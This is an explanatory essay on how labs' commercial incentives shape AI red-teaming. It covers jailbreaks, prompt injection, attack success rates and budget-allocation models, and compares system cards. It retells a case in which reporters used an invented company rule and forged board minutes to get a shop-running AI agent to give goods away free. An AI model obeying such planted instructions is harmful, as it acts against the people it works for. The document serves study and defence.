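# How commercial incentives shape what AI labs red-team

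## What red-teaming is and what has to be chosen

Red-teaming means attacking one's own system, or paying others to attack it, to find failures before someone else uses them. AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, red-team their major models before release and continue some testing afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a red team as a group of evaluators who look for vulnerabilities, limitations and potential for misuse. Some specialize in one field, and others have no fixed target. Their advantage over a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) is that they adapt. A tester who gets a refusal can reword the request, switch to another language, upload a picture instead, or try something else later.

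A general-purpose model takes requests on nearly any subject from nearly anyone, so someone has to decide what testers spend their time on. Labs are also businesses, with launch dates, large customers and reputations, and some failures hurt them far more than others. Tests that protect the business often protect the public too, but sometimes they don't.

### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red-teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop simulation that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government with the Soviet Union as the red side. The National Security Agency applied the idea to computers in the 1980s by having independent evaluators play the attacker against classified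 systems. After the September 2001 attacks the US military also took up red-teaming to counter groupthink, and trained officers to challenge the assumptions behind a plan.

AI developers mostly adopted the computer-security version of red-teaming, and *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) notes that the field's thinking about red-teaming still comes largely from those adversarial roots. OpenAI has used outside red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. In 2023 the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. Majumdar and colleagues regret that labs mostly attack a system they have already built, whereas red-teamers in the older tradition would also have questioned the design, or the decision to build it.

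### An attempt, a failure and a fix

A vending machine is a harmless example. In 2025 Anthropic, the lab behind the Claude models, put a Claude-based agent in charge of a small office shop (*Project Vend*, 2025). An agent is a model that can take actions, and this one ordered stock, set prices and answered customers on a workplace chat. That November Anthropic lent the setup to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. In Joanna Stern's account, carried by To Vima, the Journal's head of data journalism made up a company rule, then told the agent that it was breaking the rule and had to stop charging for goods. The agent dropped every price to zero.

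Anthropic had already seen this kind of failure with its own staff and had prepared a fix, which it gave the newsroom after a week. The fix was a newer model and a second agent, called the "CEO", to supervise the first. The two agents rejected price cuts for a while. Then another reporter produced a PDF of forged board minutes suspending the CEO's authority, and all prices went back to zero.

In its own shops, Anthropic found that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half after the supervisor was added. Yet the supervisor approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them helped more. Anthropic had turned to journalists partly because its employees had tired of the game and the internal attacks had slowed. It's a small case, and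 the model had fewer guardrails than the one Anthropic sells, but the forged minutes came from someone who knew about boardroom coups, which shows how much can depend on who is testing.

### The model, the product and the service

A lab can attack the model alone, the product around it, or the service that people already use.

Testing the model alone means sending requests directly to it, sometimes before the lab has done any safety training. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains that this access shows what a model is capable of, which a lab wants to know before it designs safeguards. But customers will never use that version, and the findings may be out of date by launch.

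The product adds filters that screen requests and answers, tools such as a web browser, and accounts that the company can suspend. These can make the product safer than the model alone, for example when a filter catches an answer that the model should have refused. They can also make it more dangerous, because a model that can send email can do more damage than one that only writes text. DALL-E red-teamers found that "visual synonyms", words for things that look like the forbidden thing, got past the defences against sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before deployment.

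Most red-teaming exercises test a model in isolation, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024. Testers have limited time, and a model is easier to test alone than when it is connected to tools such as a search engine and a calendar. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that red teams must test the whole system, because that is what real adversaries attack.

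Only post-release testing covers everything, including the company's monitoring and its enforcement of its own rules. But as Ahmad and colleagues point out, by the time the company learns from it, users already have access.

Each stage produces different documents. When a lab releases a new model, it publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. It may later publish a threat report, its own account of how real actors misused its models and what it did about them. Some labs also run a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws within a stated scope. Comparing a system card with a threat report is one of the few ways an outsider can check whether a lab tested for the kinds of misuse that attackers attempted.

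### What counts as an attack

Before testers start, someone should write down whom they are imitating. This is part of a threat model, which states who might cause harm, by what route, with what means and to whom. CSET's guide to red-teaming tools compares the exercise to a bank hiring people to break into its vault. The bank gives the team lockpicks and rope if it fears burglars, or personnel files if it fears someone who could talk an employee into opening the door. A team with the wrong equipment may find nothing and leave the bank feeling safe.

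The same guide gives two threat models for AI. In the first, an attacker sends a message containing hidden instructions to a company's email assistant, which reads it and sends private company data to the attacker. This is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material that a model reads make it act against its user. In the second, a chatbot gives false legal advice to someone with no legal background, who relies on it in court and gets fined. Nobody in the second case intends harm, so a tester who only simulates attackers will miss it.

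A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help the lab trained it to refuse. The attacker is the user. Many jailbreaks work for one request and fail on the next, which makes them less useful for a task that takes many requests. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests of a given kind, so an attacker can reuse it throughout a long task, and labs treat it as much more serious.

An attack surface is any route by which someone can make a system do harm. It can be software, such as a chat window or an image editor, but it can also be a web page that an agent reads or a language in which the safety training works badly.

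Testers commonly report results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the harmful result. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that a rate is meaningful only if the testers have fixed what counts as success, which harmful requests they are sampling from, and under what conditions the attacker works. The rate also depends on how testers count repeated tries. If an attack works 1% of the time and each try is independent, testers who allow one try per request will report about 1%. Testers who allow a hundred, and count the request as broken if any of them works, will report 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%, for the same model and the same attack. A low rate on one surface, such as an English chat window, also doesn't show that the rate is low on another, such as an image editor.

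### Thirty thousand cells

Every testing plan involves choosing which surface, which people and which language to cover. The people include both the attackers testers imitate and the users a failure would hurt, and the two groups call for different tests.

The primary objective of AI red-teaming, judging by existing practice, is a view of the entire "harm surface" of a system, or so *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) concludes. A multiplication shows how far off that is. Take a product with 10 surfaces, 12 kinds of harm, 50 languages and 5 user groups, all modest round numbers:

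10 × 12 × 50 × 5 = 30,000 combinations.

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) found in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that crowdworkers in published exercises spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. One such session per combination would take 15,000 to 25,000 hours, or roughly eight to twelve working years. A rich lab could pay for that, but it would get only one shallow test of each combination, on one version of one model. It would also have to find people who speak each of the fifty languages and understand, say, chemistry or self-harm. Real attackers are more patient. One reporter at the Journal spent hours and sent more than 140 messages before the shop agent went along with the idea that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962.

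Automated attackers let red-teamers make more attempts but help much less with choosing what to try. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, most of them automated, and ran simulated attacks of their own. They conclude that coverage is "largely a design decision, not a discovery". An exercise can't certify the absence of harms it wasn't set up to find, so the result for an untested combination stays unknown even when similar combinations have good results.

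Red-teamers can therefore reasonably leave most of the grid empty. Many combinations hardly matter, and a sensible threat model puts the effort where harm is likely or severe. But people have to judge which harms are likely or severe, and their employers' interests could influence those judgements.

### Who has a say

Safety staff usually set the initial priorities because, as Ahmad and colleagues report, they see the early results and know which abilities to expect. Outside experts then narrow or widen the list. The internal teams consider expected gains in capability, areas where earlier models broke the rules, and expected uses. For GPT-4, OpenAI put the natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour near the top; for the image generator DALL-E 3, it gave more weight to misinformation and biased pictures. *AI Red Teaming* (2023), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body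 that several labs founded, adds that OpenAI chose test areas for GPT-4 partly by where user interest was growing. This rule is defensible because more use means more people exposed, but commercial interest would lead to the same choice.

Product teams set the launch date, so testing that starts late or finds a complicated problem may not be finished by then. Large customers also influence what gets tested, though less visibly. A bank shopping for an email assistant will ask about data leaks, but it has little reason to ask how the free chatbot treats a fifteen-year-old.

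Courts, through damages, and insurers, through premiums, can make a lab pay for failures that would otherwise cost it nothing. CSET sees liability as one possible way to encourage better testing, but notes that the harm done by a model's output is hard to quantify. Government bodies have other priorities. A company selling a product may worry about false answers and banned content, while national security organisations care most about society-wide harm. Their concern drove earlier testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

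Governments can require testing. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies building foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, to test them and share the results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to disclose what adversarial testing they do.

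Outside testers include academics, contractors and members of the public at organised events. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public events, which led them to ask who gets to define a harm and whose interests a test protects. At public events like these, people evaluate systems a company has already built and do not directly shape those still in development.

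### The charge of theatre

When a lab picks the targets, pays the testers and decides what to publish, readers may suspect that the red-teaming is partly for show. The best-known version of this criticism comes from Feffer and colleagues, who warned in 2024 that treating red-teaming as an answer to every risk "verges on security theater". They examined six exercises from the first wave, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and early Claude models. All six found problematic behaviour, but none led a lab to withhold its model. Only half of the published accounts gave examples of that behaviour. Crowdworkers with a time limit kept returning to the harms that were easiest to produce, so harder ones may have gone untested.

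The lack of a blocked release doesn't show that red-teaming failed, because a lab that finds a flaw, fixes it and then ships has used red-teaming as intended. The same paper reports that every exercise exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. But the labs often disclosed too little for anyone to tell whether the fixes worked. Majumdar and colleagues call testing "performative" when no process turns its findings into fixes.

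Feffer and colleagues observe that an internal team may never recommend stopping a release because it has conflicting interests, and that an external team that would recommend it usually lacks the power to make it happen. They propose a modest remedy, a list of questions for labs to answer about each exercise, including why the team prioritized this particular vulnerability over others.

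## How a testing budget is divided when the lab bears only part of the harm

A team may test one vulnerability before another because the first would harm the lab and the second would harm someone else. Computer security researchers were already studying this problem in the early 2000s, and their ideas apply to AI labs with few changes.

### Who pays when security fails

*Why Information Security is Hard*, a 2001 paper by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, describes how fraud at cash machines depended on who had to pay for it. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless, and epidemics of fraud followed. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they used the money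 better.

Anderson concludes that problems are likely whenever the party who could protect a system isn't the one who suffers when it fails. In another of his examples, taken from the economist Hal Varian, computer owners might happily spend $100 on anti-virus software to protect themselves but are unlikely to spend even $1 to stop somebody using their machines to attack Amazon or Microsoft.

He also worried about who pays the testers. Under the Orange Book scheme, the US government evaluated the security of products it planned to use itself. Under the later Common Criteria, the seller paid for the evaluation, so it had a motive to look for the evaluator who would ask the fewest questions or finish soonest. A lab that hires its own red-teamers has a similar motive.

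The borne share of a harm is the fraction that the lab itself bears, through lost sales, fines, lawsuits or damage to its reputation. It's probably high when a corporate customer's AI agent leaks data, since the customer knows whom to blame and can cancel its contract. In other cases it can be very low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Its example is intimate imagery made without consent, where the victims suffer psychological and social harm that the developer doesn't bear.

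### A thousand hours on three surfaces

Suppose a lab has 1,000 hours of testing to divide among three surfaces: agents that it sells to businesses, scams written in a small language, and teenagers' use of its chatbot. All the figures in this example are invented. With no testing, each surface would produce 100 units of harm. Testers find the easy flaws first, so each hour removes a little less harm than the hour before. After h hours of testing, the harm left on a surface is

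H·exp(−h/k), with H = 100 and k = 200.

The constant k measures how slowly testing works. With k at 200, about 139 hours cut the remaining harm in half.

The lab's borne share, s, is 0.5 for the business agents, 0.05 for the scams and 0.2 for the teenagers. A lab that minimises its own loss therefore minimises the sum of s·H·exp(−h/k) over the three surfaces. One more hour on a surface lowers the lab's loss by about (s·H/k)·exp(−h/k). If that saving is larger for agents than for teenagers, the lab gains by moving an hour from teenagers to agents, and it should keep moving hours until the saving is the same everywhere. Since k is the same on all three surfaces, the lab has finished when

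s·H·exp(−h/k) = c

on each of them, for a single number c. Solving for the hours gives h = k·ln(s·H/c). The three amounts have to add up to 1,000, so

200·(ln 50 + ln 5 + ln 20 − 3·ln c) = 1,000,

which makes c about 3.23.

| Surface | Borne share | Hours, lab's plan | Harm left | Hours, equal split | Harm left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business agents | 0.5 | 548 | 6.5 | 333 | 18.9 |
| Scams in a small language | 0.05 | 87 | 64.6 | 333 | 18.9 |
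| Teenage users | 0.2 | 365 | 16.2 | 333 | 18.9 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 87 | 1,000 | 57 |

Switching to the equal split would leave the lab about 4.5 units worse off and everyone else about 35 units better off. The lab stops testing in the small language early because 95% of the benefit of any further improvement would go to others, not out of malice towards its speakers.

The harm left on each surface is c/s, which is ten times higher for the scams than for the business agents. A bigger budget lowers both figures without changing the ratio. With 2,000 hours, they would be about 12.2 for the scams and 1.2 for the business agents. Below about 738 hours, the lab would spend no time on the small language, because even the first hour there would save it less than another hour elsewhere. A lab that divided its time this way would need about 1,259 hours to reduce the total harm to 57.

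The skew arises because the lab bears a larger share of the harm on some surfaces than on others. A lab that bore only 5% of the harm on every surface would split its hours evenly, but it would have little reason to buy 1,000 hours. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models how much firms invest in safety when one company supplies a language model to several competing firms. The supplier may invest too little because the other firms don't fully compensate it for the benefits, while the competing firms generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profits. Time pressure also limits a testing budget. Anderson argues that "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" is rational in markets where the first company to gain users tends to keep them.

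A lab can divide its testing hours unevenly without ignoring other people's losses. A lab that counts every unit of harm as its own, but believes the three surfaces would produce 100, 10 and 40 units, would choose exactly the same hours as the self-interested lab, because only the relative sizes of s·H affect the division. Testing may also work faster on one surface than another, in which case k differs and even a public-minded planner would divide the time unequally. An outsider therefore can't tell from the hours alone whether a lab bears a small share of the harm or sincerely believes the harm is small. Telling the two apart requires separate evidence about who gets hurt and how badly.

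### Wrong beliefs and slower curves

Sincere judgements can also be wrong. The rule for dividing hours has the same form as one in optimal search theory, which the US Navy developed during the Second World War to look for submarines. Searchers divide the sea into cells, estimate the probability that the submarine is in each, and put the next unit of effort where it most increases the chance of detection. Hong (2026), in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, points out that such a plan is optimal only according to the searcher's estimates and can do worse in reality than another plan.

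Suppose a searcher is 90% sure that a submarine is in the first of two cells, and that y units of effort in the right cell find it with probability 1 − e<sup>−y</sup>. The optimal plan puts all of the first 2.2 units into the first cell. If the submarine is in the second, the searcher has had no chance of finding it by then, while an even split would have given a two-in-three chance. Hong proves that the effect of the mistaken belief fades if the search goes on long enough, but labs have launch dates and may stop testing before then.

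The exponential curve is probably too optimistic as well. According to Brady, Anderson and Ball in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, a large system's overall failure rate falls only in inverse proportion to the time spent testing, which matches the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems. The chance of any single bug surviving does fall exponentially, but a large system contains many bugs, and some are very hard to trigger. Doubling the reliability of such a system takes as much further testing as its developers have already done.

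If harm on the three surfaces fell in that slower way, the lab would divide its hours in proportion to the square root of each borne share, or about 513, 162 and 325 hours. The small language would end up with roughly three times the remaining harm of the business agents, compared with ten times under the exponential curve. Total harm would be about 24% higher than under an equal split, compared with 54% under the exponential curve. The small language is the most neglected surface in both cases, but the degree of neglect depends heavily on the shape of the curve, which nobody has measured for most AI surfaces.

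Brady and colleagues observe that a team debugging commercial software improves a program quickly and then reaches diminishing returns. When a different tester takes over, that person often finds important bugs right away. The value of an extra hour of testing therefore depends partly on who does it.

### When the attacker can choose

Adding up the harm makes sense when each surface has its own attackers and victims. A criminal who wants to defraud speakers of a small language gains nothing from a weakness in the chatbot for teenagers. But some surfaces are substitutable, meaning that they give an attacker the same thing, and together they are only as safe as the weakest one. Someone who wants forbidden instructions might ask in English, ask in another language, or upload a picture of the question, and needs only one of these to work.

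If the three surfaces in the example were all routes to the same harm, the attacker would use the one with the most harm left. That figure would be 64.6 under the lab's plan and 18.9 under the equal split. The hours the lab spent reducing the harm left in business agents to 6.5 would have achieved almost nothing.

The lab's plan would also be a mistake by its own standards. It bears 5% of the harm in the small language, so it would lose about 3.2 units from an attack there. If it expected attackers to look for the weakest surface, it would move to a nearly equal split, leaving the small language just weak enough to attract them, and its loss would fall to about 0.9 units. A self-interested lab would then protect the public almost as well as a well-intentioned one, but only if it foresaw how attackers would move. It would still direct the remaining attacks towards the people whose losses affect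 it least.

British banks underestimated how much fraud would shift elsewhere when they replaced signatures with chips and PINs. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) reports that fraud in shops fell, as the banks had expected. But criminals then used cloned cards at foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection, and fraud in purchases made without the physical card rose much more than forecast.

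Even a very well-funded defender has trouble finding every bug. Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy, an attacker with a day job, tests for 1,000 hours a year and finds one bug. Brian, the defender, has 10 million hours. Anderson gives him a 10% chance of having found Paddy's bug after a year, though his figures imply 1%. Brian's odds improve a lot if a single fix removes a large family of bugs, and the same should hold for a safeguard that stops many related jailbreaks at once.

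Rival labs can also be substitutes for one another. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian compares a shared defence to the wall around a city. Safety may depend on the builders' total effort, on the lowest point of the wall, or, if there are several walls, on the highest one. When the lowest point matters, the builder with the smallest benefit relative to cost sets the height for everybody, since nobody gains by building higher. Adding builders then tends to reduce safety.

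If a scammer can choose among five equally capable chatbots, the least careful company determines how well people are protected. A lab can then argue, with some justification, that more testing would only send the scammer to a competitor. The argument is much weaker when the user is a teenager who uses that lab's app every evening and isn't looking for a way around its safeguards.

The remedies also differ. Where total effort counts, Varian finds that effort reaches the right level if whoever can prevent the failure most cheaply pays a fine equal to everyone else's losses. In the three-surface example, this fine would raise every borne share to 1. Where the lowest effort counts, making one party pay for every failure isn't enough in general. Varian recommends a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and only those who fall below it pay.

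### Plans that an attacker can watch

Stackelberg security games are a standard way for game theorists to handle an opponent who adapts. The defender first commits to a plan for protecting a set of targets with limited resources. The attacker observes the plan, then picks one target. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using these games to assign reviewers to fields such as coding, medicine and law. The US Coast Guard, the Federal Air Marshals and the police at Los Angeles airport have already used them to schedule patrols.

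For each target, the defender and the attacker each have one payoff if it is attacked while covered and another if it is attacked while uncovered. Coverage never makes the defender worse off or the attacker better off. In the simplest version one side's gain is the other's loss, but this need not be so. Coding errors may be frequent and minor while medical errors are rare and serious, so an hour of review can be worth more in medicine even if it finds fewer mistakes.

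An invented example shows why a lab might randomise what it tests. The lab has one team, which can check one of two surfaces each month. An attacker gains 10 from the first surface or 5 from the second if the team isn't there, and nothing if it is. If the team always checks the first surface, the attacker goes to the second and gains 5. If the team instead checks the first surface with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3, the attacker can expect 10 × 1/3 from the first or 5 × 2/3 from the second, which is about 3.3 either way. Knowing these probabilities doesn't help the attacker, who can't see which surface the team has chosen that month.

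Kim and colleagues argue for randomised or varied audits because even a small leak about a fixed routine can help somebody avoid it. They accept that attackers rarely see the whole plan. Assuming that attackers do see it is a precaution, because a plan that holds up against a well-informed attacker should also hold up against one who knows less.

The proposal has many difficulties. To set the payoffs, the defender needs to know how bad each failure would be, and rare disasters matter more than the average error. Models and attackers change during the game. Human experts, weaker AI models and automated tests make different kinds of mistakes, and nobody has a common framework for comparing them as defensive resources. A failure may also appear only when a model combines several tasks, which makes the targets harder to separate and count than the terminals at an airport. Finally, the defender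 has to infer attackers' goals from limited evidence such as jailbreak logs.

The division of the budget also depends on whose losses are included in the game. In the two-surface example, a lab that bore no losses from failures on the second surface would be just as content to check the first one every month, and the attacker would then go back to collecting 5.

### Waiting to see what gets attacked

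A lab could reasonably reply that it doesn't know where attackers will go, so it should cover the obvious surfaces, watch what happens and fix whatever they exploit. The best support for this reply is a model by Böhme and Moore, in which a defender faces 25 possible threats and knows what each defence costs, but has only a rough idea of which attacks are cheap. The attacker knows which are cheap, and in each round uses the cheapest one still open if it is profitable. The asset at stake is worth $1 million, and each successful attack costs the defender $25,000.

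With moderate uncertainty, a defender who has to make every decision at the start builds 12 defences and suffers attacks in 2.4% of rounds. A defender who can add more later starts with 9 and suffers attacks in 6.1% of rounds, but earns a higher return on security spending (52.8% against 31.2%) because less of the money goes on threats that never occur. At high uncertainty, the first defender builds nothing, while the second builds 7 defences and learns where to put the rest.

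Under this result, even a lab that bore all the harm could sensibly leave some surfaces untested at first, which is another reason not to treat every gap in testing as evidence of bad incentives. But Böhme and Moore count only the defender's private costs. They acknowledge that waiting can harm others and that public policy may need to make up for it.

Waiting works in the model because attacks there are frequent, affordable and visible. If an attack might come only once in twenty years, the defender learns nothing useful before it arrives. A company also can't treat a deadly outbreak as one of a series of $25,000 losses. A defender who never hears about an attack can't respond to it. Someone who loses their savings to a fraudulent message may never learn that a chatbot wrote it, and the lab may miss the message in its own records if none of its staff read the language it was written in.

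Majumdar and Chavan (2026) show in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* that a defender facing a finite number of possible attacks will eventually block them all, provided that each unsolved attack keeps some minimum chance of discovery in every round, repairs work, and later updates don't undo them. For 1,000 attacks with at least a 1% chance each, about 990 rounds are enough to be 95% sure of having blocked everything. At 0.1%, it takes about 9,900 rounds. If nobody looks for attacks on a surface, the chance of discovery there is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. Incident reports can reveal some of these attacks, but only after someone has been harmed.

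They also distinguish preventing a break-in from ending it sooner. In one of their numerical examples, a defender who can also pay for faster repair reduces the expected time under attack from 0.58 to 0.25 units, but the probability of a break-in stays at 0.58. Faster repair helps if the attacker is using a stolen account day after day, but does little if the attacker needs only one answer.

A defender could instead try to make attacks unprofitable from the start. Majumdar and Chavan show that, with repair speed fixed, full deterrence is worthwhile only if a one-unit increase in the rate at which testers find flaws costs at most L·c/(2·v·r). Here L is the defender's loss per unit of time under attack, c is the attacker's cost of effort, v is the attacker's gain per unit of time, and r is the productivity of the attacker's searching. In their main example the limit is 1. A lab that bears only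 5% of the harm would replace L with 0.05·L, which lowers the limit to a twentieth of its original value.

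## What the labs' own reports say they test

Labs seldom publish how many hours their red-teamers spend on each surface, so outsiders have to rely on system cards. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, and OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) two days later. Fable and Mythos are the same model. Fable is open to everyone and blocks risky tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is directly available only to people and organisations Anthropic has vetted.

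Both labs released successors in November. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, went through Anthropic's new card section by section in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and the card's main headings match the old ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) moves the tests for biological, cyber and self-improvement dangers from the tenth section to near the front.

### Two cards side by side

The table compares the September cards and includes one figure from Anthropic's November card. Among the outside testers, METR and Apollo Research are research groups that study autonomous and deceptive AI, Gray Swan is a security company, and UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.

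| | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of harm | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, influence campaigns, self-harm, disordered eating, political bias, election integrity, misbehaviour by the model itself | Biological and cyber misuse, violence, self-harm, sexual content, hate, fraud, false answers, misbehaviour by the model itself |
| Languages | Two multilingual tests of ability; no safety heading names a language | No safety heading names a language |
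| User groups | Children, people at risk of self-harm, people with eating disorders | Users under 18, people at risk of self-harm |
| Agents and tools | Malicious coding and computer use; prompt injection in coding, computer use and browsing | Harmful requests to agents, connected plugins, prompt injection, realistic office work |
| Images and voice | Images among the tests of ability; no heading for voice | Forbidden requests that mix text and images; no safety heading for voice |
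| Outside testers | METR on AI research; others on prompt injection and cyber safeguards | Gray Swan on prompt injection; UK AISI and Apollo Research on the model's own behaviour |
| Amount of testing | 16 people in each of two biology exercises (November card, quoted by Mowshowitz) | A simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks |

A lab may have run a test even if its report has no heading for it. A set of harmful requests can include some in Hindi, for example, and a lab may run tests that it never publishes.

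Page counts give a rough idea of what a lab thinks it has to explain. Anthropic's card is about 210 pages. The section on whether the model itself behaves as intended takes 49 pages, and the one on catastrophic risks takes 31. Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, bias and elections take 18 pages combined, about two of them on child safety. The assessment of the model's welfare takes another 27. OpenAI devotes about 27 pages to how well people can catch misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning, and about two to users under 18. Page counts are a poor measure of effort, since a lab can run thousands of child-safety prompts and report them in one chart, while an unfamiliar experiment needs pages of explanation.

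The surfaces in the table match what the labs sell. Anthropic tests prompt injection in coding, computer use and browsing, all tasks that businesses pay for its agents to do. An injected instruction could also do the most damage in these tasks, so the match alone is weak evidence about motive.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives extreme risks similar prominence. It assesses misuse under the company's Frontier Safety Framework, starting with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then cybersecurity. The weapons chapter covers threat modelling, independent outside testing and the possibility that the model deliberately underperformed.

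### How the labs say they choose

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a written risk framework that names a few dangers and sets thresholds for them. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model reaches the first chemical and biological threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had passed CB-1 but not CB-2. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it can, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. In response, OpenAI strengthened safeguards even for its own staff.

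These thresholds give labs a business reason to test for disasters. Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that it can offer Fable to all users because of strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. If those safeguards failed their tests, Anthropic would lose its largest market for the model. In this area, the lab's interests align with the public's.

The thresholds still leave a lot to judgement. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but complains that nobody has made clear what score would have crossed the threshold. Anthropic also ran an influence-campaign test on a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards, and the score fell within the range Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. It classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to separate strong models and used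 simulated people as targets. Both are good reasons to distrust a test, but Anthropic wanted to release the model and also decided whether the result counted.

Regulation also affects the choice. Anthropic ran most of its tests in-house, but it also hires outside evaluators as part of the framework it wrote to comply with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice.

Other tests come from new products and incidents. OpenAI's tests with images date from the launch of ChatGPT Agent. When it launched always-on agents called dots in late September, it added an appendix about them to the GPT-6 card. OpenAI also tightened its controls on training and testing after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures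 of incidents during cybersecurity tests.

OpenAI also builds tests from real use. New models were scoring near the top of its older safety tests, so it made what it calls Production Benchmarks, with conversations representative of difficult cases that existing models were handling badly. It uses similar material in tests for teenagers, including cases of emotional reliance, and for agents. This is a sensible way to find known weaknesses, but the supply of cases depends on who already uses the product and which failures the company notices. People who rarely use the chatbot, or whose language the reviewers read poorly, will contribute few examples, so a lab could follow this method in good faith and still keep testing cases from the same users.

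Both labs also check for the opposite mistake, refusing harmless requests. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards wrongly block fewer uses than Fable 5's did at launch, though it kept a wide safety margin. Customers notice wrongly blocked requests immediately, so labs have a commercial reason to measure them.

Invited testers can widen the range of risks a lab tests for. Ahmad and colleagues described how outside experts, when OpenAI began working with them, could add to the priorities its staff had set. Microsoft has since tried to bring in people from more places through its External Red Team Alliance, which works with universities, researchers and regional experts to identify new risks. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) introduced the alliance in July. The regional experts matter most for coverage because they may recognise a local scam or a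 coded insult that a team at headquarters would miss.

### Three weeks before a launch

Testers need time with something close to the finished model. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gives the dates of its testing for one recent launch. SecureBio got access to the model on October 26 and gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. On November 6, OpenAI sent updated versions that were candidates for launch. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17.

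SecureBio had 18 days in total, only seven of them with the launch candidates. It still found an important flaw. With the separate biological filters switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. Earlier models had refused more often in the same test. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so another layer of protection had covered the flaw.

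The schedule worked because SecureBio found the problem early. If SecureBio had reported it only in the final report, OpenAI would have had to either fix it, check the fix and look for side effects within four days, or postpone the launch. Postponing is expensive when models come out this quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra arrived 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, and Fable 5.2 arrived 69 days after Fable 5.1.

A short testing period also has a reasonable explanation, since a lab can't hand over a launch candidate before one exists, and SecureBio had its tests ready from previous models. Eighteen days is probably enough to rerun a prepared test, but inventing a new kind of attack, or finding and briefing experts in a neglected language, could easily take longer.

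Labs sometimes correct their reports after launch. Nineteen days after publishing GPT-6 Astra's card, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had set the test up incorrectly the first time. It also said more about the limits of its alignment tests, adding that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

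### The same attack with different instructions

Two labs can test the same harm and get results that can't be compared because they gave their testers different instructions. In a 2026 study of these instructions, Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 cases, made up of 38 exercises with human testers and 190 automated methods. They identified 13 dimensions along which the instructions vary, including length, payment, the expertise asked of participants and forbidden actions. One exercise asked people to "make the AI behave badly", while others named a single risk and divided it into categories. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

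The experiment used five sets of instructions that Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and UK AISI had given to human testers. A language model rewrote each set to ask for physical harm, psychological harm or "autonomy harm" at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets in total. For physical harm, the broadest version asked only for physical harm, the middle one for loss of life, and the narrowest for instructions for making the poison ricin.

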